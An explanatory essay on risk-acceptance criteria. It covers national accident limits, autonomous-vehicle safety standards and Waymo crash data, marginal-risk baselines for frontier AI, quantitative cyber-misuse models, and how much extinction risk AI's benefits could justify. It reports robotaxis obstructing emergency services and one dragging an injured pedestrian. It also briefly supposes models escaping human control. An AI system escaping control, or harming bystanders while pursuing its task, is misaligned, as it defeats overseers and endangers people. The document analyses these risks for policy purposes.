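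Under the 0.001/N limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. The Netherlands and Switzerland give catastrophes much more weight by dividing by N² instead, so such an accident must be 100 times as rare. The table shows the highest yearly frequency each country tolerates, calculated from the formulas in the Federal Railroad Administration review.

| Country and activity | Upper limit | 10 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
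|---|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous goods | 0.1/N | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| US, natural gas plants | 0.001/N | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Netherlands, fixed facilities | 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Switzerland, fixed facilities and road tunnels | 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The lower limits, below which a regulator accepts the risk, differ even more. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million a year for British transport of dangerous goods to 1 in 100 billion a year in Switzerland. The British formula in the railroad review gives 1 in 10 million instead. The Swiss limit is therefore 100,000 times lower than the first British figure and 10,000 times lower than the second.

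Accident records cannot show that a Swiss tunnel meets a limit of 1 in 100 billion per year, because the universe is only about 14 billion years old. Engineers have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts, the traffic and the number of people nearby, and if they forget one type of accident, the true risk could be many times higher than their figure. Hong Kong treats any accident with more than 1,000 deaths as unacceptable, which implies a limit of zero for such accidents. Ehrhart and colleagues say that a frequency of exactly zero is hard to prove, and that many analysts prefer a limit that keeps falling as the number of deaths rises.

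A plant needs limits on both individual and societal risk, and so does an oil pipeline. A pipeline that avoids every city may have a low societal risk, since few people could die in any one rupture. But it may run past a single village, where each resident faces a risk that no regulator would allow near a city. A limit on societal risk alone would let the company build it there.

### Why the limits differ so much

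Part of the gap between the Swiss and British limits arises because they cover different areas. The Swiss limit applies to each 100 metres of road tunnel, while the British one applies to a whole community near a road, railway or port. If each of the 100 sections in a 10-kilometre tunnel were exactly at the Swiss limit of 1 in 100 billion, the chance for the whole tunnel would be 1 in a billion, which would make the gap 100 times smaller.

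Limiting deaths per kilometre can also treat two equally harmful routes differently. Suppose two railway lines, 10 and 100 kilometres long, each have one death every 1,000 years on average. The short line has ten times as many deaths per kilometre, so a limit set between the two rates would forbid it and allow the long one. Ehrhart and colleagues therefore recommend a single limit for the whole route.

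Other differences reflect what people want rather than engineering. A regulator that divides the allowed frequency of an accident by N², where N is the number of deaths, has decided that society should spend more to prevent a death in a catastrophe than a death in a smaller accident. A regulator that divides by N instead counts every death equally, however many people die in the same accident.

Legislatures also contribute to the differences in limits. Lave and Romer (1981), in *A Survey of Safety Levels in Federal Regulation*, found that the US Congress had told some agencies to work towards zero risk and others to balance risks against benefits, but more often had left them "immense discretion". Two agencies could therefore set very different limits and both obey the law.

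A surprising number of regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues think most of them copied the figure. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that the figure is right than if each had chosen it independently. The limit may still be sensible, since a risk that small adds only about one ordinary day's risk of death to each year of a person's life.

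### A machine with one job

Among AI systems, this kind of reasoning applies most directly to driverless cars. They do one task, driving, and police and insurers have recorded human drivers' crashes for a century. General-purpose models do many tasks and have no comparable record of human performance.

The obvious limit for a driverless car is that it should be safer than a human driver, which the industry calls "positive risk balance". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that this was the main criterion in the public messages of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and its former rival Cruise. The limit is easy to understand and measurable in principle, but it depends on which human driver is used for comparison. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a robotaxi that is safer than average might still be less safe than a sober taxi driver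 in a new car with automatic brakes.

Some robotaxi passengers might otherwise have taken a bus or train, which are much safer than cars. If robotaxis attract these passengers, deaths could rise even if each robotaxi is as safe as a human driver. Whether to compare a robotaxi with a car or a bus therefore depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled, which crash statistics don't include.

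Industry standards use a different criterion, "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines an unreasonable risk as one "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition doesn't specify who judges or which concepts are valid, so a company that claims to meet the criterion is as free to choose its own limit as one that promises to avoid "intolerable" risks.

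In practice, engineers list the ways a vehicle could malfunction, reduce the risk from each, and call the vehicle safe when no single risk is unreasonable. Koopman and Widen object that the standard doesn't require engineers to add the risks together. If 1,000 hazards each caused one death per 10 billion miles, each might look negligible, but together they would cause ten deaths per 100 million miles, about eight times the rate on American roads. The method also rates a malfunction as less risky if a driver could regain control, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so.

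Two later standards fill some of these gaps. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that work as designed but whose design doesn't handle some real-world situations, such as a vehicle that fails to recognise a construction worker because its training data included too few people in yellow clothing. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, covers the risk from the whole vehicle and requires a safety case. The company writes the safety case itself and uses it to set the level of acceptable risk.

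Waymo's own engineers use the broader criterion, making absence of unreasonable risk their goal. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) considers hazards in the vehicle's hardware and software, in how it drives, and in how the company runs the service. On this approach, a good crash record is evidence that a car is safe enough, but isn't sufficient on its own.

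That record is good. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, studied the company's first 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, compared with benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities. The company has an interest in the result, but small errors in the benchmark could not explain differences this large.

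These figures are much less informative about deaths. At the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about 0.7 deaths over the same 56.7 million miles. A fleet with no fatal crashes over that distance might be far safer than human drivers or slightly more dangerous, and researchers would need several hundred million miles of data to tell. Until then, they have to assume that a car that injures fewer people also kills fewer.

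### Koopman's objection to averages

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, think even a sound comparison of deaths would not be enough. They imagine a driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths.

Suppose 1,000 people die each year, 200 of them pedestrians. With the new system, 500 die. Pedestrian deaths double to 400, while other deaths fall from 800 to 100. The system meets the positive risk balance criterion because total deaths fall. But it benefits mostly people in vehicles, at the expense of pedestrians who may never have paid for a ride. Hansson would probably call the pedestrians' exposure unacceptable, because the system doesn't work to their advantage.

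Rejecting the system, however, would leave 500 more people to die each year, and those people have families too. Most people are pedestrians at some times and passengers at others, so the system would lower the typical person's total risk. But this argument fails for someone who can't drive or afford a taxi and walks everywhere, because that person's risk would double.

Often nobody would have to choose between reducing total deaths and protecting pedestrians. If a car kills pedestrians because its software recognises them poorly, the company can probably improve the software, and the ALARP test would require it to do so at any reasonable cost. A rule that compares only total deaths gives the company no reason to make the improvement once the car has passed. The choice is necessary only if pedestrians are still worse off after the company has made every affordable improvement.

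The crash data from Waymo suggest that this hasn't happened with injuries. Koopman and Widen's example was hypothetical, but robotaxis have shifted other risks onto outsiders. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Eleven of those were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls. Typically a car stopped because its software couldn't determine what to do, which lowered the car's risk of crashing but left a fire engine stuck behind it.

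No investigation conclusively showed that any of these delays had hurt somebody. Comparing crash rates would not reveal such harm, because those rates exclude patients who die when an ambulance arrives late.

In another case, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her. It stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over with her underneath. Its operator described this as a freak event. Koopman and Widen answer that a vehicle that has hit someone should not move again until it has located them. A company could have the lowest crash rate in the country and still be at fault for omitting this check.

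American regulators already act on a vehicle's particular behaviours as well as its average safety. NHTSA can order a recall when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and historically it hasn't asked whether the vehicle is safer than others overall. One recall concerned a system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Koopman and Widen expect that people would object to a machine built to break traffic law even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented more rear-end collisions than they caused crashes of other kinds.

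Koopman and Widen therefore want to define safety as meeting a set of constraints. These would usually include a limit on total deaths. Others might forbid a company from raising the risk to pedestrians, testing immature vehicles mainly in poor districts, or blocking fire engines. They also want the safety case to specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, which the existing definitions leave out.

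This would catch every case in which the average improves but somebody is worse off. It would also give companies and regulators much more to disagree about. Pedestrians may want cars to brake whenever anyone approaches the kerb, while passengers and the drivers behind them may want fewer sudden stops. Koopman and Widen describe their definitions as the start of a discussion and offer no rule for deciding between these preferences, so someone would still have to decide how many extra rear-end injuries to accept to save one pedestrian's life.

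## Why these limits do not carry over to general-purpose AI

Regulators of airliners, reactors and robotaxis know what the machine is for, how much people use it and roughly how often similar machines have failed. A numerical limit depends on all three. A general-purpose model can do tasks as different as writing a wedding speech and writing malicious software, and there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, how to measure the model's use, or how often its worst failures happen.

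### What counts as a failure

Engineers can list an airliner's possible failures because everyone agrees that it has to fly and land safely. Language models have no such agreed purpose. Suppose a model finds a weakness in a hospital's computer network. The model has done its job well if the hospital hired the person who asked, but the same answer could lead to a disaster if a criminal asked. Engineers can't tell from the answer alone whether the model failed.

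Under risk management standards, developers start by writing down the intended use. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains, developers of frontier AI also have to consider uses they never intended, and their methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. What a model can do depends on how users word their requests, which tools they connect to it and what software other companies build around it. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

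Regulators could set a separate limit for each use. A hospital that uses a model to read X-rays can define what counts as an error, count the X-rays and compare the model with its radiologists. But separate limits don't help with criminal uses, because criminals won't register them.

Some people object that a developer can't foresee or answer for everything people do with a model, any more than a power company can for electricity. Koessler and colleagues call this a valid concern, but point out that courts face the same problem, since the law doesn't hold people responsible for everything they help to cause. A regulator would have to specify which effects count. They suggest that limits on the developer make most sense when a single event could do great harm and no other company stands between the developer and the harm. On that view, limits on X-ray errors might mainly apply to the firm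 that sells the X-ray software, while limits on attacks planned with the developer's own chatbot would apply to the developer.

### Per query, per user or per year

Aviation regulators can set their limit per flight-hour because twice as much flying means roughly twice as many accidents, but chatbots have no obvious unit of use that is similarly proportional to harm.

Suppose 100 million people each send a chatbot ten queries a day, and criminals who use it cause ten deaths a year. (These figures are invented.) That is one death per 36.5 billion queries, one per 10 million users per year, or ten per model per year. The per-query figure is not meaningfully comparable to aviation's one in a billion, though it is far lower, because a query may be anything from a request for a recipe to an instruction that sets an AI agent working on its own for hours.

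If the company gained another 100 million harmless users, its risk per query would halve, although the same ten people would die. A limit per query would therefore reward the company for being popular. A yearly limit for the whole model would avoid this, but it would be a poor measure of other harms. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that harms such as bad health advice probably increase with the number of users, so a rate per user suits them better. The same model may therefore need separate limits, in different units, for different harms.

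Even a "per model" limit is ambiguous, because other companies adapt models and build them into their own products. If ten firms each retrain a model slightly for their customers, a regulator could count one model or eleven. Counting eleven would permit eleven times as much harm, because each model would get its own allowance.

### Too few accidents to count

Suppose that no AI-assisted attack has killed 1,000 people in the roughly four years since chatbots came into wide use. If such attacks happened at a steady average rate of r per year, the chance of four years without one would be e^(−4r), which is 5% when r is 0.75. Four years without such an attack therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 0.75 per year. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 per year would take about 30,000 years without one. Models also change every few months, so the record of old models is weak evidence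 about new ones.

When engineers can't wait for accidents to show how risky a technology is, they calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts, as they do for reactors. Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet do this reliably for frontier AI, because researchers understand little about how the systems work or why they fail. The necessary information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points.

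Records of smaller incidents and near misses would help, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes serious gaps in these records. Reporting is mostly voluntary outside the European Union, databases record different details, and there is no shared definition of a reportable incident. The databases over-represent high-profile cases of misuse and capture slowly accumulating harms poorly. If the number of entries doubled, we wouldn't know whether AI was causing more harm or attracting more attention.

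### One hospital attack, four choices

Before deciding how much risk is too much, companies and regulators have to decide which risk to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe four choices:

- Harms: they could count deaths, injuries, economic damage or something else, and could combine different kinds of attack or treat them separately.
- Period: 12 months would fit the business year, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a yearly limit could miss it.
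- Place: the American nuclear goals cover only people near a plant, but companies sell AI worldwide, so a limit for AI may need to have no border.
- Causation: at a minimum, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model. A regulator might also exclude indirect effects, so that an attack by a malicious user counts but the harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI does not.

An example with invented figures shows how much these choices matter. In a country of 50 million people, criminals break into hospital computers, lock the files and demand a ransom. They succeed 20 times a year without AI and 30 times a year after a company releases a new model.

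An average attack costs $8 million. It also causes 0.1 deaths in the hospital within a year, because staff can't reach records or use equipment. Late diagnosis or treatment causes another 0.2 deaths over the following five years. Neighbouring hospitals have to take in diverted ambulances, and the delays there cause 0.1 more deaths. The country has one-twentieth of the extra attacks worldwide.

| What the company counts | Extra deaths from one year of attacks |
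|---|---|
| Deaths within 12 months, in the attacked hospitals, in one country | 1 |
| Those, plus later deaths from delayed treatment | 3 |
| Those, plus deaths in neighbouring hospitals | 4 |
| All of these deaths, worldwide | 80 |

If the company had promised to cause no more than ten extra deaths a year, it would stay within that limit on the first three counts and exceed it eightfold on the fourth. If it had set a limit on economic damage instead, the figure would be $80 million in this country or $1.6 billion worldwide, and the deaths wouldn't count toward it.

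A limit on individual risk would give yet another answer. Four deaths among 50 million people is a risk of 0.08 micromorts per person, far below the one micromort a year at which HSE asks for no further reduction. Counting worldwide raises the number of deaths to 80 but lowers the risk to 0.01 micromorts per person, because the deaths are spread over eight billion people.

Each of these counts is valid, but the limit has to match the count. Koessler and colleagues point out that a narrower scope calls for a lower limit, since it covers a smaller part of the total risk. In this example, a limit of one death on the narrowest count is equivalent to a limit of 80 on the broadest. A company that announced its limit first and chose what to count after estimating the risk could almost always find a count that kept it under the limit.

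### Compared with what?

The ten extra attacks are the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline. The absolute risk is all 30 attacks. A regulator that judged the company by absolute risk would blame it for the 20 attacks that would have happened anyway, even if its model were useless to criminals.

Marginal risk is often easier to measure, too. Researchers can give a model to half of a group of novices and see how much further they get than the others, without knowing how many criminals exist. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for AI that replaces an existing process. Often nobody knows how accurate the old process was, because outcomes take years to appear or cost too much to check, and people may assume it is safe only because they have used it for so long. Even then, it may still be possible to compare the old and new systems.

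The increase should be measured as a number of attacks or deaths, not as a percentage. Koessler and colleagues point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Someone still has to choose the baseline. The table continues the hospital example, in which the new model brings the total to 30 attacks a year.

| Baseline | Attacks without the new model | Extra attacks |
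|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 10 |
| Only the company's previous model | 26 | 4 |
| All existing models, including competitors' | 29 | 1 |
| A competitor's equally capable model, due next month | 30 | 0 |

The last baseline makes the company's model look harmless because of something its competitor hasn't yet done. If the competitor reasons the same way, both can release dangerous models while claiming to have added no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

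Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly considered competitors' models when judging marginal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned in their policies at the time that if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a developer that keeps strict safeguards on its own model may do little to protect anyone.

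For misuse, this reasoning holds only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Some of these conditions may fail. For example, someone attacking a hospital may not know that a little-known model would help, or may lack the computers to run it. The company would also need to know what the competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work, and even its own model and safeguards are hard to assess.

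The reasoning is even weaker for accidents. If a second company removes its safeguards against bad health advice, more people will get bad advice. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could roughly double the chance that at least one escapes.

Every company's marginal risk can be zero even when the harm is certain. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

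A reader of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave a more extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides what happens to the world, and has only a 10% chance of having made its AI safe. The chance of catastrophe is:

(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

With two developers, it would be (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or 86.4%. Each of the three could therefore say that it adds only 2.88 percentage points. These add up to less than nine points, which leaves about 80 for which no developer takes responsibility.

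The post also compares AI companies to a careless virus laboratory with a 1% chance per month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of another equally careless laboratory wouldn't make the first one acceptable. I agree, but this isn't an argument against using marginal risk, because the first laboratory would still add almost one percentage point to the monthly risk of a pandemic. Marginal risk is an excuse only when somebody else would have caused the same harm, as in the asbestos case.

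### Ten negligible increases

A baseline that includes the latest models rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one. Suppose ten companies each release a model that raises the risk by 1% of its previous level, and each company calls its increase negligible. After ten releases, the risk is:

1.01 × 1.01 × … × 1.01 (ten times) = 1.01^10 ≈ 1.105

The total has risen by 10.5%, although no company added more than about 1%. In the hospital example, 20 attacks a year would become 22. If each company made ten such releases, the risk would be 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times its original level, and there would be 54 attacks a year. Every release would have passed a rule that allowed a 1% increase over the previous one.

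A company could also get around such a rule by taking smaller steps, as the LessWrong post points out. If a new model would raise the risk by 5%, the company could instead release five intermediate versions that each raise it by about 1%, and the hospitals would end up with the same number of attacks.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this the danger of a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. A "pre-AI" baseline stays fixed at, for example, the technology of 2023. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The paper recommends that developers specify their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

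A fixed baseline, by contrast, overstates how much risk a single release adds. The hundredth release adds about half an attack a year, but comparing it with a world without AI would attribute all 34 extra attacks to that release. Companies could instead publish both figures. The increase over existing models would show how much difference the new release makes, and the increase since 2023 would show whether the total has become too high.

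If the total risk is too high, somebody has to decide which developers must reduce their share. Aviation regulators divided an allowance of risk among the possible failures of an aircraft. To divide one among AI developers, a regulator would need authority over all of them, and they are based in several countries.

### What remains unsettled about acceptable risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which 29 researchers published in February 2026, covers every stage of risk management from planning to mitigation but offers no solutions of its own. Several of the problems it describes concern the criteria for accepting a risk.

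The most basic problem is connecting these criteria to actual harm. Companies mostly set capability thresholds and often neglect outside factors, such as the number of attackers and how well their targets defend themselves. Two countries could face very different risks from the same model if only one had protected its hospitals. Capability tests also miss some harms, including many rights violations.

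No one has settled how to combine different risks into one decision. A model might slightly increase the risk of cyberattacks, discriminate against some job applicants and erode trust in the news. To add up these harms, an analyst would have to give each one a weight, but there is no agreed way to weigh a death against a thousand unfair job rejections. The total may also leave out harms that are hard to count.

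The review raises the question of whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. If safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, as Habli defines it, then it must. But some risk managers use the "globally at least equivalent" principle, under which they may accept an increase in one risk if they reduce another by at least as much. Suppose the new model causes four extra deaths through hospital attacks but prevents five by helping hospitals find weaknesses in their networks. The principle would allow the release, but that decision would be harder to defend if the five lives saved were all in rich hospitals and the four deaths all in poor ones.

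According to the review, cost-benefit analysis is also unlikely to work well for frontier AI. Climate and disaster planners sometimes test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does reasonably well in most of them. That approach remains largely untested for AI.

The paper classifies most of these problems as conflicts with established risk management or failures to implement it, not as a lack of scientific consensus. Better data would therefore help, but someone would still have to decide what to count and how much of it to accept.

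### Attempts to put a number on it

Researchers can still quantify AI risk to some extent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into tracing the steps by which a danger leads to harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. The open-problems review describes several teams that have tried at least part of this. One team estimates how much AI reduces an attacker's costs at the hardest steps of an attack, and another adapts methods from the aerospace and nuclear industries.

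The most detailed attempt comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The team, led by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each one estimates the expected yearly damage from four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

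In the hospital example, 50 gangs might each make four attempts a year, with a 10% chance of success per attempt and $8 million of damage per successful attack. That gives 20 successful attacks and $160 million of damage a year. If AI allowed each gang to make five attempts a year with a 12% chance of success, there would be 30 successful attacks and $240 million of damage.

The team first estimated the factors for attackers who used little or no AI, based on intelligence about cyber threats, past cases and expert review. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI with a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks that test models on hacking tasks. This makes it possible to update the estimate when a new model scores higher. But once models can solve every task, the benchmarks can't show how much more dangerous the next model is.

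For one of the nine kinds of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with ranges of uncertainty, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other eight, the researchers used language models in the role of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then drew values at random from these ranges many times to estimate the range of possible damage for each kind of attack.

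In seven of the nine cases, the modeled total risk was higher with the best AI systems at the time of the study than without AI. The estimates rose significantly again for an AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task. All four factors contributed to the increases. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

The experts' estimates were highly uncertain. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the frequency of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other factors have no fixed upper limit. Their estimates also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they agreed least about the most capable AI.

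The simulated experts broadly agreed with the human experts about probabilities, but they often expected AI to increase the other factors much less. They were also more confident, especially about very capable AI. This is worrying because most of the study's estimates came from the simulated experts. If the human experts were right, the estimates of total risk in the other eight cases may be too low and their ranges too narrow.

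Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that other experts could see where they disagreed.

Multiplying uncertain factors makes the final estimate more uncertain than any of them. If the true value of each of the four factors could be double or half its estimate, the estimate of yearly damage could be 16 times too high or too low. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, and if they are independent, a more typical error would be a factor of four. With an error of that size, the $240 million estimate would represent a range from $60 million to $960 million.

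Small errors can also have a large effect on the marginal risk. If the chance of success with AI were 11% instead of 12%, the total damage would fall by 8%, from $240 million to $220 million, but the extra damage from AI would fall by 25%, from $80 million to $60 million.

Publishing the calculation also makes it easier to catch a company that adjusts its assumptions until the result is low enough. As a further safeguard, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different steps, so that none of them can easily manipulate the final figure. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the chance that an attacker obtains the pathogen, and another the chance that the attacker releases it successfully.

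A regulator can use an uncertain estimate by adding a safety margin. Suppose it allowed each model to cause up to $200 million of extra damage a year, and one company's model was estimated to cause $80 million. If that estimate could be off by a factor of four, the true figure could be $320 million, so the regulator could require an estimate of $50 million or less. The company would then have to add safeguards or delay its model, even though the model probably meets the limit. If better evidence reduced the error to a factor of two, the regulator could accept any estimate up to $100 million, and the company could release the same model unchanged.

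## How much catastrophic risk the benefits of AI could justify

Many regulators limit a person's risk of death from a technology to 1 in a million per year. If an AI might kill everyone, each person's risk of death from it is the same as the chance of extinction. Applying the limit to that AI would therefore allow a 1 in a million chance per year that all eight billion people die.

Now suppose they started from a limit on large accidents instead. At an American natural gas plant, accidents that kill 1,000 people or more must have a frequency below 1 in a million a year, and the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Eight billion is eight million times 1,000, so extending the limit to extinction gives:

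1/1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = 1 in 8 trillion per year

The two answers differ so much because the individual limit does not depend on how many people share the risk. If eight billion people each have a 1 in a million risk of dying each year, the average is 8,000 deaths a year. The gas plant's limit allows an average of only 0.001 deaths a year from a 1,000-death accident, and that maximum is the same however many people the accident could kill.

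### Why the extension is disputed

The gas plant's limit applies to one plant, and a country can have many. If the world had one plant for every 1,000 people, and each just met the limit, together they would kill an average of 8,000 people a year, which is exactly what the individual limit allows. Treating an AI model as one more plant gives a limit of 1 in 8 trillion, but someone who thinks of AI as a whole industry that serves everybody can argue for a much looser one.

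The result also depends on which country's formula we extend. The British upper limit for transporting dangerous goods would allow extinction once in 80 billion years. The Dutch limit for fixed facilities, under which the allowed frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, would allow it once in 64 sextillion years (64 followed by 21 zeros). Regulators set these limits for accidents that a country would survive, so they don't measure how much worse extinction is than a very large accident. If we also count the loss of all future generations, even a proportional limit may be too lenient.

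Almost any powerful technology might raise the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8 trillion. A regulator who applied that figure literally as a limit would have to forbid nearly all such technologies or claim more precision than any estimate has.

### What researchers expect

Another starting point is nuclear safety, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared with AI. The United States aims to limit each nearby resident's risk of being killed in a reactor accident to 1 in 2 million a year. Giving everyone on Earth the same protection from AI would mean keeping the yearly chance of extinction below that level. Even this limit may be too lenient, because a reactor accident would leave most people alive.

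Researchers' estimates of the danger are far higher. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which participants debated and revised their forecasts over several months. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, put it at 0.38%.

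The 0.38% risk, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 100 times the nuclear goal. The 5% risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 1,000 times the goal, though it includes outcomes in which people survive. These figures are judgements rather than calculations from past cases, and they predate most of the models now in use. But they would have to be too high by a factor of 100 or more for the risk to meet even the nuclear goal.

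The risk of extinction from AI would be intolerable under existing limits, but regulators chose those limits for technologies with much smaller benefits. Whoever sets a limit for AI should consider the benefits AI might offer, and greater benefits would justify a looser limit. HSE's rule that no benefit can justify a risk above the upper limit seems to forbid this, but Koessler and colleagues think the rule applies only once a limit has been set. They also recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse, and extinction is the most serious and least reversible harm.

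### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to weigh AI's benefits against its catastrophic risk. He started from the value people put on their own lives. Americans typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year.

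In his simpler model, society decides how many years to run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but might kill everyone. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% for each year the AI runs. Running it for one more year adds 10% to consumption in every future year of a person's life, but brings a 1% chance of losing all those years. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so the expected loss for each future year is 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should run the AI. If the chance of extinction is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should never start.

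As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing (γ = 1), society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, at a total risk of extinction of:

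1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%

If each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before (γ = 2), society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

In Jones's richer model, the only risk of extinction comes at the moment society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. The model discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year, before allowing for deaths. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in exchange for different benefits. "Unlimited consumption" means that AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

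| Benefit of AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption, death rate halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would improve each year of life by only a sixth. On Jones's scale, being dead scores zero and a year of life at today's American consumption scores 6. Doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it to 7. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that improvement anyway.

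Longer lives don't lose value in this way. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and each added year would be worth at least as much as a year now. If AI did this and left growth at 2%, Jones's formula with γ = 2 would still justify a 26% risk of extinction. So most of the 29% in the table comes from longer lives, and very little from faster growth.

Jones wanted to find out what the decision to stop AI depends on, and doesn't claim to know whether society should stop it. He considers values of γ close to 1 unappealing because they justify almost any gamble for infinite wealth. If we set those values aside, the acceptable risk depends mostly on whether AI would help people live much longer. A company that promised only faster growth could justify a risk of a few per cent at most, while one that could truly promise to double lifespans could justify a risk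 of more than 25 per cent.

### Bostrom's case for accepting surgery

Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher known for his work on human extinction, goes much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers the case of AI that is far more capable than people, and counts only the interests of those now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Russell and others have drawn, because a healthy person who refuses to play stays healthy.

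Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live another 1,400 years on average. With an extinction risk of x, launching the AI lengthens the average life if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% comes from a calculation that allows only two choices, now or never, so it is not the risk at which Bostrom would launch. If safety research can reduce the risk, waiting may be better. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, waiting a year brings it down to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of a very long life, so the delay also loses about two points. With a starting risk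 of 50%, waiting a year would gain five points and lose only a little over one, and his model recommends waiting 9.4 years.

His formula also gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

| How much the risk falls per year | Launch when the risk reaches |
|---|---|
| 1% of its value | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

In this model, a 15% chance of extinction is worth accepting if researchers can reduce it only slowly, but not if they could halve it within a year. Under HSE's ALARP rule, whether a risk is acceptable also depends partly on how easily it can be reduced.

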